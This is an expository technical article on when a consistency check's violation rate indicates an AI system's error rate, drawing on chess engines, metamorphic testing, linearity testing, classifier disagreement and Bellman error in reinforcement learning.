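# Validating Consistency Checks Where the True Answer Can Be Computed

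## What a consistency check is and why it needs validating

A consistency check tests an AI system when nobody can grade its answers. The evaluator asks the system several related questions whose true answers must fit together in a known way, and looks for cases where the system's answers do not. Each such case is a violation, and the share of tested cases that produce one is the violation rate. Researchers have proposed these checks for systems that outperform every available judge, and for questions that nobody can answer yet, such as forecasts. A system with few violations may still make many errors, so researchers need experiments with known answers to test whether a low violation rate indicates a low error rate.

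For example, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far above human level. The test used randomly generated positions without pawns or castling rights, along with rotated and reflected copies of each. The board's orientation matters in chess only because pawns move in one direction and a king can castle only with a rook on its original square. Without pawns and castling, perfect play must therefore lead to the same result from a position and its copies. In one case, Leela estimated White's chance of winning at 1% before rotation and 71% after it. Even someone with no chess expertise can see that at least one of those estimates is badly wrong.

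### What a violation proves

The general definition that Fluri and colleagues give has two parts. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the questions and y₁, …, yₙ their true answers, which exist even though the evaluator does not know them. A check pairs a relation P among questions with a relation Q among answers, such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

A model f is consistent with the check if, whenever P holds among the questions, Q holds among the model's answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). For the chess example, P is "x₂ is x₁ rotated, and x₁ has neither pawns nor castling rights", and Q is "y₁ = y₂". Q can also be an inequality. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. For an event and its negation, Q is that the two probabilities sum to one.

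If Q fails among the model's answers, at least one of them is wrong. To see why, suppose they were all right, so that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. Since P holds, Q holds among the true answers, so it would also hold among the model's answers. A check is sound if every violation proves an error in this way. The method is attractive because this argument doesn't require knowing the value of any yᵢ.

The argument shows only that at least one of the two numbers is wrong. If White can force a win in the rotated position, the 1% was wrong; if the position is a draw or a loss for White, the 71% was. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, report a similar inconsistency in GPT-4. The model answered "neutral" when asked whether one sentence followed from another, but "entailment" for a paraphrase of the same input. The researchers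 had to read the sentences and work out the answer themselves to tell that "neutral" was correct.

When the answers are numbers, requiring exact equality is too strict, so the evaluator has to choose a tolerance. If two answers should be equal but differ by 70 points, we still know that at least one is off by 35 or more. But the violation rate depends heavily on the tolerance. For Leela's evaluations of rotated and reflected boards, it falls from 19.1% to 0.08% as the permitted gap grows from 0.05 to 0.5, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).

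Passing a check proves much less than failing one. If Leela had given White 71% in both copies of a drawn position, both answers would have been wrong, but the check would have found no violation. A mistake that the system repeats across all the questions of a check is called a shared error. Shared errors are the main reason a low violation rate can mislead.

All of this assumes that the rule is true, and sometimes it is not. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested six language models on 500 chess positions and their left–right mirror images. In 349 of the pairs, the original position had castling rights that the mirror image cannot have, so the two positions differ in their legal moves and need not have the same value. Hu and colleagues kept a pair only if the engine Stockfish scored both positions within 80 centipawns (0.8 of a pawn) of each other and gave them similar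 chances of winning. This is a sensible repair, but it reintroduces a judge, so the check is only as sound as Stockfish's evaluations.

Consistency checks are harder to get right in natural language, because two phrasings that look equivalent may describe slightly different events, and swapping in a synonym can change what a sentence means. Cho and colleagues inspected 937 violations by hand and report that around 60% were true positives. They trace most of the false alarms to the limits of the method on natural language and find no fault specific to large language models. A violation of this kind of check is therefore evidence of an error, but not proof.

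There is one more choice hidden in the phrase "violation rate", namely what to divide by. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradiction runs both ways, so a model that finds a contradiction between A and B must also find one between B and A. One version of BERT, an early language model, broke this rule on 18.6% of all sentence pairs. Among the pairs where it had predicted a contradiction in at least one direction, it broke the rule on 60.3%. Both figures are correct. The lower one flatters any model that seldom predicts a contradiction at all, since such a model rarely gets the chance to break the rule. (The rotation check avoids the problem, because its condition concerns only the positions, and the evaluator makes sure that it holds.)

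Li and colleagues also show that ordinary errors are a special case of violations. A labelled example can be treated as an unconditional rule that the model must give the labelled answer. If all the rules are of this kind, the violation rate is the error rate. The practical difficulty is knowing how far short of the error rate a check will fall when the evaluator doesn't have the correct answers.

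### The same idea in software testing

Software testers were writing about how to check a program without knowing the right answer in the 1990s, before the studies of chess engines and language models described above. Testing a program requires what they call an oracle, a procedure for deciding whether an output is right, and many programs have no practical oracle. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this "oracle problem" with the sine function. Few people could say whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12). But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and see whether the results match.

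Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the technique under that name in a 1998 technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. For a large network, confirming that no shorter path exists is about as hard as the original problem. But if the connections run both ways, the shortest distance from x to y equals the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the endpoints and compare the lengths. Their sample program has a bug in the line that updates distances, and it returns a plausible path of length 34 from c to a. Running it from a to c, and separately on the two parts of the route, reveals the bug.

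Earlier authors had already used mathematical identities to check numerical programs. Chen and colleagues took the asymmetry described above, that a rejected output is wrong but an accepted one is not necessarily right, from the computer scientist Manuel Blum's work on program checkers. They added a wider range of relations and built new tests from tests that the program had already passed. The formal definition in use today, an input relation that implies an output relation, is the same as Fluri and colleagues' P and Q in different notation. The approach has since been widely applied to language models. Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations for language tasks from 44 papers, none older than 2018, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the two fields.

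Software testers also developed a way to judge a check, which is to plant known faults in a program and count how many the check exposes. In one experiment that Segura and colleagues describe, relations chosen by an automatic method exposed 655 of 988 planted faults and missed the other third. Several other studies in their survey conclude that a relation works best when the second run differs as much as possible from the first, for instance by passing through different parts of the code. This is probably because two runs that follow the same path hit the same bug and make the same error.

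With a trained AI system the interesting faults are the ones that nobody planted. To count those, the validator needs the right answers.

### Ranking, estimating and flagging

A consistency check needs no validation when it is used only to show that a system has made an error, because a single violation of a sound check proves that. The main result of Fluri and colleagues, that a superhuman chess engine makes blunders a novice can recognise, relies only on this inference. Validation becomes necessary when someone uses the number of violations to measure how correct the system is. People do this for at least three purposes, and evidence that the count is valid for one purpose does not show that it is valid for the others.

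Consistency checks are often used to rank systems by how much they should be trusted. This requires that violation rates put the systems in the same order as error rates do, and the natural test is to measure both for many systems and compare. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) takes this approach, plotting each forecaster as a point with accuracy on one axis and consistency on the other.

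Estimating how often a particular system is wrong requires more information than ranking several systems. Suppose that three systems get 10%, 20% and 30% of their answers wrong, and that a check on pairs of questions finds violations in 1%, 2% and 3% of the pairs. The check ranks the systems correctly, but each violation rate is only a tenth of the system's error rate. To convert violation rates into error rates, the evaluator must know how strongly errors on the questions within a check are correlated (the error correlation), and must have some reason to think that this correlation is the same for every system.

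A consistency check can also be used for flagging, where the user wants to know which of a single system's answers to discard or send to a human. In the same invented example, 100 pairs from the best system contain 200 answers, 20 of them wrong. Only one pair shows a violation, and it contains at most two of the wrong answers. A user who discards that pair and relies on the rest keeps at least 18 wrong answers. So a violation rate that ranks systems perfectly may still be nearly useless for flagging wrong answers.

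In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked two recent models finance questions, with several variants of each question, and found that 60% of the wrong answers came from cases where the model's answers agreed closely with one another. They also point out that many evaluation methods treat consistency as a stand-in for correctness, but researchers have rarely tested this assumption on wrong answers.

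### Where the right answers come from

Each of these tests needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer, obtained independently of the system under test. A check can therefore be validated only where it is unnecessary, because an evaluator who has the answers can count errors directly. Evaluators hope that the results also hold where the answers are unknown, and this hope is better founded when more kinds of ground truth give the same result.

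The most reliable reference answers are computed. An endgame tablebase is a database that lists, for every chess position with up to a fixed number of pieces, whether perfect play leads to a win, a draw or a loss. A program builds it by working backwards from all the checkmates. Complete tablebases reach seven pieces, kings included. Leela's pawnless positions had eight, so no complete tablebase can be used to find out which of Leela's two numbers was wrong. Tablebases leave out castling, which suits the rotation check. Their builders also use a consistency check: a position listed as mate in three single moves must lead to one listed as mate in two. Because this check covers every position and ends in checkmates that anyone can confirm, passing it everywhere rules out a shared error, a guarantee that checks on AI systems do not have.

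A few games have been solved, which means that computation has established their result under perfect play. Checkers (a draw) has been solved only from the starting position, while Connect Four (a win for the first player) has been solved from every position. Similarly, in small reinforcement-learning tasks, where a system learns from rewards, a program can calculate the true value of every state.

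In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, but Lean does not check whether that statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. *Fyan* (2026), which concerns the translation of textbook mathematics into formal statements, reports that a re-examination of 300 such statements found 29 that did not match the text, although they had originally been labeled faithful.

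The ground truth for a forecast is whether the event happens, so an evaluator has to wait to score the probability that the system gave. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right probability, so forecasters average over many questions. They usually use the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

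The last kind of known answer is one that experts have marked, as in the keys to professional exams. Zhang and colleagues chose finance partly for this reason: the Chartered Financial Analyst exams come with professionally validated answers, while in much real financial work nobody may share the correct ones. An answer key is limited by what its writers know, so it is unreliable where the system knows more than they do. Where the writers do know enough, even a small key can be very useful. Zhang and colleagues advise anyone who wants to filter answers by consistency in a new field to have a small sample labelled first and count how many of the errors the filter lets through.

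## What a violation rate implies about the error rate

A violation rate guarantees a minimum error rate, even without a labelled sample. A maximum is harder to get, and the results that give one require an extra assumption, either about the questions or about how the system makes mistakes.

### The minimum error rate

Suppose a sound check asks the system questions in groups of n, and a share V of the groups produces a violation. Each of those groups contains at least one wrong answer, so 1,000 groups contain at least 1,000V wrong answers out of 1,000n. The average error rate over those questions is therefore at least V/n. For example, if 10% of pairs produce a violation, at least 5% of the answers are wrong. The error rate equals this minimum only if every wrong answer causes a violation and no group contains two wrong answers.

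A similar argument works for numerical answers that should be equal. Let v be the true value and let a and b be the system's two answers. Then

|a − b| ≤ |a − v| + |b − v|,

so if the gap between a and b is above d, the two errors add up to more than d, and the larger one is more than d/2. (The evaluator can also do without a threshold, since the average error over many pairs is at least half the average gap.) Checks between successive states of a game or task obey bounds of their own, because small errors can add up along the way.

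These minimums can be very low. Fluri and colleagues compared each of Leela's pawnless positions with seven rotated or reflected copies and recorded the largest difference, which was above 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. Since each group has eight boards, at least 0.07% of the evaluations must have been off by more than 0.125. At the stricter tolerance of 0.1, the violation rate was 6.1%, so at least 0.75% must have been off by more than 0.05. Because both figures are only minimums, neither is a good estimate of how often Leela is wrong.

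The minimum also holds only for the questions the evaluator asked, in the proportions asked. Pawnless positions with four pieces a side are rare in master games, so these minimums do not carry over to ordinary chess. If the evaluator searches for failures, the minimum covers only the positions the search found. Fluri and colleagues also ran such a search, using an evolutionary algorithm to find positions that maximise inconsistency.

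One of the BERT models that Li and colleagues tested scored about 90% on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The researchers then looked at unlabelled triples of sentences where the model predicted that the first entailed the second and the second contradicted the third. The first must then contradict the third, but the model did not predict this in about 46% of these triples. If the rule is sound, at least 15% of the model's answers about those triples were wrong, compared with about 10% on the test. The two results are compatible because the triples were not test questions and were selected using the model's own predictions. Across all triples, a BERT model broke at least one of four such rules only 4.7% of the time, which implies an error rate of at least 1.6%.

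### Why there is no maximum

A chess program that calls every position a draw passes all the checks that Fluri and colleagues ran on Leela. Its evaluation stays the same when the board rotates, when the players swap sides and when a player makes a forced move. Similarly, if a forecaster assigns 50% to everything, its probabilities for an event and its negation sum to one, and it never rates a World Cup win as more likely than surviving the group stage.

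The evaluator can catch this forecaster by asking about three outcomes of which exactly one must happen, since its probabilities will sum to 150%. But adding checks doesn't solve the general problem, because a forecaster with coherent but mistaken beliefs, such as that Argentina will win every match, passes every check on probabilities. With yes/no questions whose answers should match, a system that is always wrong produces no violations, just like one that is always right.

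Some real models behave much like the constant answerer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) studied language models that grade the outputs of other models, and found that they often agreed because they kept giving the same dominant label, such as "safe". The paper recommends also reporting a chance-corrected measure, which discounts the agreement expected from the label frequencies alone. This detects a grader that gives the label "safe" almost regardless of the input, but not one that varies its labels and repeats the same mistakes.

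### How error correlation hides errors

We can calculate exactly how many errors the simplest kind of check misses. Suppose two yes/no questions must have the same true answer, and the system gets each wrong with probability e. A violation occurs when exactly one answer is wrong. If both are wrong, the answers match and the check misses both errors.

Let e₁₂ be the probability that both are wrong. Each answer is then wrong on its own with probability e − e₁₂, so V = 2(e − e₁₂). The error correlation r is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two errors:

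r = (e₁₂ − e²) / (e(1 − e)).

It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Solving for e₁₂ and substituting gives

V = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r).

With an error rate of 5%, the violation rate is 9.5% at r = 0, 1.9% at r = 0.8 and zero at r = 1. In 10,000 pairs, the expected counts are:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong (a violation) | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
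| 0 | 25 | 950 | 9,025 |
| 0.8 | 405 | 190 | 9,405 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 9,500 |

Every row contains 1,000 wrong answers out of 20,000.

The evaluator has to infer e from V. Suppose the violation rate is 1.9%. If errors are independent, the error rate is just under 1%. At r = 0.8 it is 5%, and at r = 0.95 it is about 25%. Assuming independence therefore gives nearly the lowest possible error rate, since the error rate must be at least V/2, which is also just under 1%.

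Differences in r can also give a less accurate system a lower violation rate. A system with a 5% error rate and r = 0.5 has a violation rate of 4.75%, while one with a 10% error rate and r = 0.8 has a violation rate of only 3.6%. For the violation rate to stay at a tenth of the error rate as the error rate rises from 10% to 30%, r has to stay close to 0.94.

The correlation depends on the check as well as on the system. Some AI judges that choose the better of two answers tend to prefer whichever comes first, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that this bias can survive averaging over repeated trials. Asking such a judge the same question again will mostly reproduce the mistake, but swapping the order of the answers can expose it. The paper also found that individually consistent judges can disagree with one another, so comparing different judges may reveal errors that repetition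 misses.

None of this gives the evaluator a value for r. To measure it, someone has to count the pairs in which both answers are wrong, and without ground truth these look the same as the pairs in which both are right. (The formula is also specific to yes/no questions with equal error rates. Where the possible answers are win, draw and loss, two wrong answers can differ from each other, and then the check does notice.)

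### Linearity testing

In some mathematical problems, few violations guarantee that a program is close to satisfying the rule everywhere. The best-known example is in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1990). Its simplest version concerns functions that take a string of n bits and return one bit. Such a function is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, where addition is bit by bit without carrying. Each linear function computes the parity of some fixed set of positions (whether the number of 1s there is odd or even), so there are 2ⁿ linear functions.

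The test picks x and y at random and compares f(x + y) with f(x) + f(y). If it fails with probability V, then f agrees with some linear function on at least a share 1 − V of all inputs. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short proof. For each set S of positions, let c_S = 1 − 2D_S, where D_S is the share of inputs on which f differs from the parity of S. Two facts from Fourier analysis are that the squares c_S² sum to 1, and that the cubes c_S³ sum to 1 − 2V. Therefore

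1 − 2V = Σ c_S³ ≤ (max c_S) · Σ c_S² = max c_S = 1 − 2D,

where D is the distance from f to the nearest linear function. It follows that D ≤ V.

Each check uses n = 3 questions, so the minimum derived earlier gives D ≥ V/3. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves this lower bound within a formal theory of efficient computation, up to small approximation terms. The violation rate therefore determines the distance to the nearest linear function to within a factor of three.

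That function may still be the wrong one. A program that should compute the parity of all n bits but ignores the last bit never fails the test, yet it is wrong on half of all inputs. A program that always returns 0 never fails either, because the constant 0 is a linear function.

To rule out such programs, the tester has to know something about the right answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how Blum and colleagues did this for a program that computes the remainder when x is divided by R. A faulty program that returns the remainder of 2x satisfies the linear rule perfectly. But it fails the "neighbor test", which adds 1 to the input and checks that the answer goes up by 1 (or wraps around to 0).

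For multiplication modulo R, the combined test needs about 6,900 linear tests and 192 neighbour tests for 99% confidence. It rejects the program if more than 1 in 144 of the linear tests or more than 1 in 4 of the neighbour tests fail. With 99% probability, it rejects a program that is wrong on at least 1/16 of inputs and passes one that is wrong on at most 1/864. Between those error rates, neither result is guaranteed.

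Ordinary integer multiplication needs no neighbour test, because its linear rule already contains part of the answer. The tester adds x₁ and x₂ in a system where numbers wrap around at 2ⁿ, and multiplies each of them by y. Whenever the sum wraps, the two products must add up to exactly 2ⁿy more than the product of the wrapped sum and y, so a program that always returns 0 fails the test.

If a program passes, the user can also use it to correct its own errors. To find the value at x, the user picks a random y and computes f(y) + f(x + y). If f differs from a linear function on a share ε of inputs, then for every x this sum equals the linear function's value at x with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Repeating with fresh values of y and taking the most common answer makes the result more reliable.

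Chess and forecasting have nothing comparable. The linear rule connects every input to every other, so it exposes almost any large error that isn't itself linear. The rotation rule connects a chess position only to its seven copies, so an engine can be wrong about any number of positions without violating the rule, as long as it makes the same mistake on all eight boards for each position.

### Disagreement between separately trained networks

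Making an assumption about the system is another way to get a maximum. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and measured how often the two gave different labels to new images. This is a consistency check, since the true label is the same whichever classifier answers. If both classifiers have error rate e, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0 to 2e. In the experiments it was close to e.

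On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, pairs of networks that differed in both training data and starting weights had an average error rate of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of images. More surprisingly, the two rates were still close when both networks learned from the same data and differed only in the order in which they saw it, with an error rate of 33.5% and disagreement on 30.2% of images.

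Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. The ensemble is the collection of networks that the training procedure could produce, and its confidence in a label is the share of those networks that choose it. The ensemble is calibrated if, among the images where its confidence in a label is q, that label is correct for a share q of the images.

The proof is simple when there are only two labels, A and B. Consider the images for which a share q of the networks say A. Two networks picked at random disagree on these images with probability 2q(1 − q). By calibration, a share q of the images really are A, and a random network is wrong on those with probability 1 − q. The rest are B, and it is wrong on those with probability q. The average error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. The two rates are equal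 for every q, so they are equal over all images.

Calibration supplies the missing value of r in the correlation formula. With two labels and a 5% error rate, the disagreement rate equals the error rate only if r is about 0.47. The theorem also covers a single model that gives probabilities, if the evaluator samples two answers from it, so it is relevant to language models whose probabilities are calibrated on the questions at hand.

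Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble predicts for itself, so the theorem reduces to the claim that this prediction is right if the ensemble's confidence is accurate. Checking the confidence requires labels from the same kind of data, which could be used to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the final version of their paper.

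The evaluator also cannot check calibration on one dataset and assume that it holds on another. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them there and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. On both sets, calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The guarantee therefore weakens for the inputs where an evaluator most needs it. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the empirical pattern seems more robust than the theorem meant to explain it. This is encouraging for ranking but gives no guarantee about a new system.

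### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With at least three classifiers, an evaluator can sometimes recover their individual error rates without any labels. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that two yes/no classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate is therefore

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

If errors are independent, e₁₂ = e₁e₂, and the equation becomes 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Three classifiers give three such equations in three unknowns. If every pair agrees 90.5% of the time, all three classifiers have the same error rate e, and (1 − 2e)² = 0.81. Both e = 5% and e = 95% satisfy this equation, so we have to assume that the classifiers do better than chance to conclude that e is 5%.

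Platanios and colleagues tested this on NELL, a system that learns facts from the web. Its classifiers decide whether a phrase belongs to one of 15 categories, such as whether "Monongahela" names a river. The classifiers use different kinds of evidence, such as the phrase's spelling or the words around it. When the researchers assumed that three classifiers made independent errors, their estimates of the error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the range from 0% to 50%. NELL's designers had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent, but pairs of classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times as often as independence would imply. For classifiers with 5% error rates, this would correspond to r ≈ 0.42.

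Without assuming independence, there are more unknowns than equations. Four classifiers have 15 individual and joint error rates but only 11 agreement rates. Platanios and colleagues therefore chose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the data allow. This worked well on NELL, where the average deviation fell to 0.5 points and the estimates ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. It worked less well for classifiers that used brain scans to identify which of two story passages a person was reading. Those estimates were off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 points with eight.

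Preferring near-independence is reasonable for classifiers that look at different evidence, but not for one language model answering several versions of a question, where shared errors are the main worry. If the model repeats most of its mistakes, the solution closest to independence attributes the high agreement to low error rates. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes the underlying criticism that the correlation between errors is a separate unknown, so no algebra can recover it from the error rates.

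Later work has tried to learn more from the same observations. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (2017) adds logical constraints between different questions (for example, a phrase that names an animal does not also name a city) and reports better estimates than competing methods. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, makes no assumptions about correlation and asks which scores are logically possible. Suppose a classifier labels ten items, calling four "a" and six "b". Without these counts, there are 286 possible combinations of how many items truly have each label and how many of those the classifier got right. Only 35 combinations fit the counts, but they include both a perfect score and a score of zero.

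Corrada-Emmanuel uses this reasoning to build an alarm for AI judges. The user sets a minimum accuracy for each label, and the program checks every possible composition of the answer key. For example, if there were eight real ties, a judge that declared only three ties found at most three of them. The alarm goes off if no composition would let all the judges meet the minimum. At least one judge has then certainly fallen short, however correlated their errors are. But if the judges agree completely, the method cannot rule out any level of accuracy.

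## Checks between successive states: Bellman error and value error

A check that compares successive states of a task can give an upper bound on the real error, as well as a lower one, if it covers every state. Researchers have studied this kind of check most closely in reinforcement learning. In simulated tasks, they can compute the true answers, so they have measured both the violations and the errors.

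### Values and the Bellman equation

A fixed policy is a rule that picks a robot's action in every state. Under that policy, the value of a state is the total reward the robot will collect from there on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. If the robot earns one point per step forever and γ = 0.99, the value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

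The values of successive states must fit together. Let v(x) be the true value of state x, r the reward for the next step and x′ the state that follows. Then

v(x) = r + γv(x′).

This is the Bellman equation. In the example, 100 = 1 + 0.99 × 100. (If chance affects what happens next, the right-hand side is an average over the possible next states.)

A learning system has only an estimate Q(x) of each value. The Bellman error, Q(x) − (r + γQ(x′)), is the amount by which the estimates violate the equation, and an evaluator can compute it without knowing v. The value error, Q(x) − v(x), is the difference between the estimate and the true value. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues examined how well the Bellman error indicates the value error in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022). They estimated values for pairs of states and actions, but the reasoning is the same.

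### How errors of the same sign cancel

Substituting the true values into the definition gives

Bellman error at x = (value error at x) − γ × (value error at x′).

If the system overrates both states by similar amounts, the two errors nearly cancel. Suppose it overrates every state by 1, so Q = v + 1. In the robot example, its estimate is then 101 everywhere, the equation gives 1 + 0.99 × 101 = 100.99, and the Bellman error is only 0.01.

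Now suppose the errors have random signs, so Q = v ± 1 and each estimate is either 101 or 99. The value error is still 1 in size everywhere. But the Bellman error is 1.99 when 101 precedes 99, and its average size over all steps is 1. The second system is as accurate as the first, but its average Bellman error is 100 times as large. An evaluator who tolerates gaps of up to 0.05 would find no violations in the first system and violations on half the steps in the second.

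We can also hold the Bellman error fixed and vary the value error. A system that outputs 200 in every state has a Bellman error of 200 − (1 + 198) = 1, the same average size as that of the system with random signs, but its value error is 100. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the two errors can even rank functions in opposite orders, in any task and by any margin, so that the function with the lower Bellman error in every state has the higher value error in every state.

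There are limits to how far apart the two quantities can get. The value error at x equals the Bellman error at x plus γ times the value error at x′. Applying this repeatedly turns the value error into a discounted sum of all the Bellman errors from x onwards. If none of them exceeds C in size, the sum is at most C(1 + γ + γ² + …) = C/(1 − γ). In the other direction, each Bellman error combines one value error with γ times another, so it cannot exceed 1 + γ times the largest value error. If C is the largest Bellman error, then

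C/(1 + γ) ≤ largest value error ≤ C/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the largest value error lies between about 0.5 and 100. The same bounds hold for averages over the states the policy visits. Estimating 200 in every state reaches the upper bound, and errors that alternate between about +0.5 and −0.5 reach the lower bound.

The upper bound is still a stronger guarantee than the rotation check in chess provides. If the Bellman error is zero in every state, every estimate is correct. An error shared by the estimates still produces some Bellman error, because the estimates have to agree with the known rewards. These rewards supply part of the right answer, as the neighbour test does for modular arithmetic.

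### Missing transitions

The upper bound holds only if the evaluator checks every state that the policy can reach, and real datasets omit some of them. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, s₀ and s₁, in which every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The dataset contains only the transition from s₀ to s₁. If the system assigns 99 to s₀ and 100 to s₁, the check detects no violation, because 99 = 0 + 0.99 × 100. Any pair of numbers in that ratio also passes, so the error can be arbitrarily large even when there are no violations.

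The Bellman error can also be large at a state whose value estimate is correct. If the system estimates 0 for s₀, which is correct, and −100 for s₁, the Bellman error at s₀ is 99. This violation proves that one of the two estimates is wrong, but the wrong one is for s₁, whose own Bellman equation cannot be tested with the data.

### The experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues

To see whether these failures also occur outside contrived examples, Fujimoto and colleagues looked for them in five standard simulated robots. The policy came from a fully trained agent. Both the simulator and the policy were deterministic, so they could find a state's true value by resetting the simulator to that state and running the policy for 1,000 steps.

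They trained neural networks to estimate values in three ways:

- Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both Q(x) and Q(x′) to shrink the squared Bellman error.
- Fitted Q-evaluation holds r + γQ(x′) fixed as a target, moves only Q(x) towards it, and updates the target as training goes on.
- The Monte Carlo method ignores the Bellman equation and fits the total rewards that followed each state.

The first dataset had one million on-policy transitions, steps the robot took under the policy whose values the networks had to learn. Residual minimisation generally produced the lowest Bellman error, followed by fitted Q-evaluation and then Monte Carlo. But residual minimisation typically had the highest value error. The ordering was the same when the researchers used 50,000 transitions or trained for ten times as long.

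They then collected off-policy data with noisy versions of the policy. At noise level 0.5, the robot took a completely random action half the time and a perturbed version of the policy's action otherwise. Each cell below gives the mean squared Bellman error, followed by the average value error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Robot | Residual minimisation, on-policy | Fitted Q-evaluation, on-policy | Residual minimisation, noise 0.5 | Fitted Q-evaluation, noise 0.5 |
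|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 / 0.03 | 38.96 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.50 | 144.04 / 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.23 / 0.63 | 169.78 / 0.22 |
| Walker2d | <0.01 / <0.01 | 0.05 / <0.01 | 0.26 / 0.43 | 35.38 / 0.21 |
| Ant | 2.54 / 0.16 | 37.95 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.56 | 343.37 / 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 1.11 / 0.06 | 45.58 / 0.02 | 0.07 / 0.63 | 483.69 / 0.10 |

On Humanoid with on-policy data, fitted Q-evaluation had about 41 times the squared Bellman error of residual minimisation but a third of its value error. Bellman error was an even worse indicator of value error with off-policy data. When residual minimisation used noisy data instead of on-policy data on Humanoid, its Bellman error fell from 1.11 to 0.07, while its value error rose from 6% to 63% of the average true value. Someone who looked only at Bellman error would have concluded that the system had improved.

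Residual minimisation can remove a mismatch between two estimates by making the second wrong in the same way as the first. Fitted Q-evaluation cannot adjust its target directly, which is probably why it performed better than residual minimisation when data were missing. Training a forecaster to be consistent carries a similar risk of making its forecasts agree without making them accurate.

To isolate cancellation from missing data, Fujimoto and colleagues also trained on a single run of 1,000 on-policy transitions, including its end, so that no relevant transition was missing. On HalfCheetah, residual minimisation had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.39. Monte Carlo had 2.76 and 2.75. Across the five robots and three methods, the ratio of value error to Bellman error ran from 0.72 to 77, which covers much of the range that the theory allows. (The check did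 not always mislead. On Ant and Humanoid, Monte Carlo had the lowest value of both errors.)

Bellman error ranked functions trained by the same method better, but only on states that the policy itself visits. When the researchers measured both errors on-policy, the correlation between Bellman error and value error was 0.74 to 0.99 among functions trained by residual minimisation on datasets with different noise levels. For fitted Q-evaluation it was 0.72 to 0.81 on four robots and 0.11 on Humanoid, after they dropped the 30% of functions with the highest Bellman errors. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that functions trained in the same way have similar biases, so cancellation affects them about equally. But when they measured both errors on slightly noisy data (level 0.1), the correlation for residual minimisation was negative on all five robots, between −0.46 and −0.83.

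### Drift in an undiscounted game

A game such as chess has no discounting and no reward until the end. The final value is 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if White loses. With best play on both sides, the value stays the same after every move, so an engine's evaluation should too. Fluri and colleagues' recommended-move check tests this over one step by comparing the evaluations before and after the recommended move.

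With γ = 1, the bound C/(1 − γ) is infinite, but summing over the remaining moves bounds the error by C times the number of moves left. Suppose that White is losing and both sides play perfectly for 60 more moves (counting each player's turn as one move). The engine starts at +0.2, lowers its evaluation by 0.02 per move and reaches −1 at the end. Each change is well below a tolerance of 0.05, so the check finds no violations. But the first evaluation is wrong by 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 and favours the losing side. A tolerance of 0.05 gives no useful bound 60 moves from the end, since 60 × 0.05 = 3 and the error on a scale from −1 to 1 can never exceed 2.

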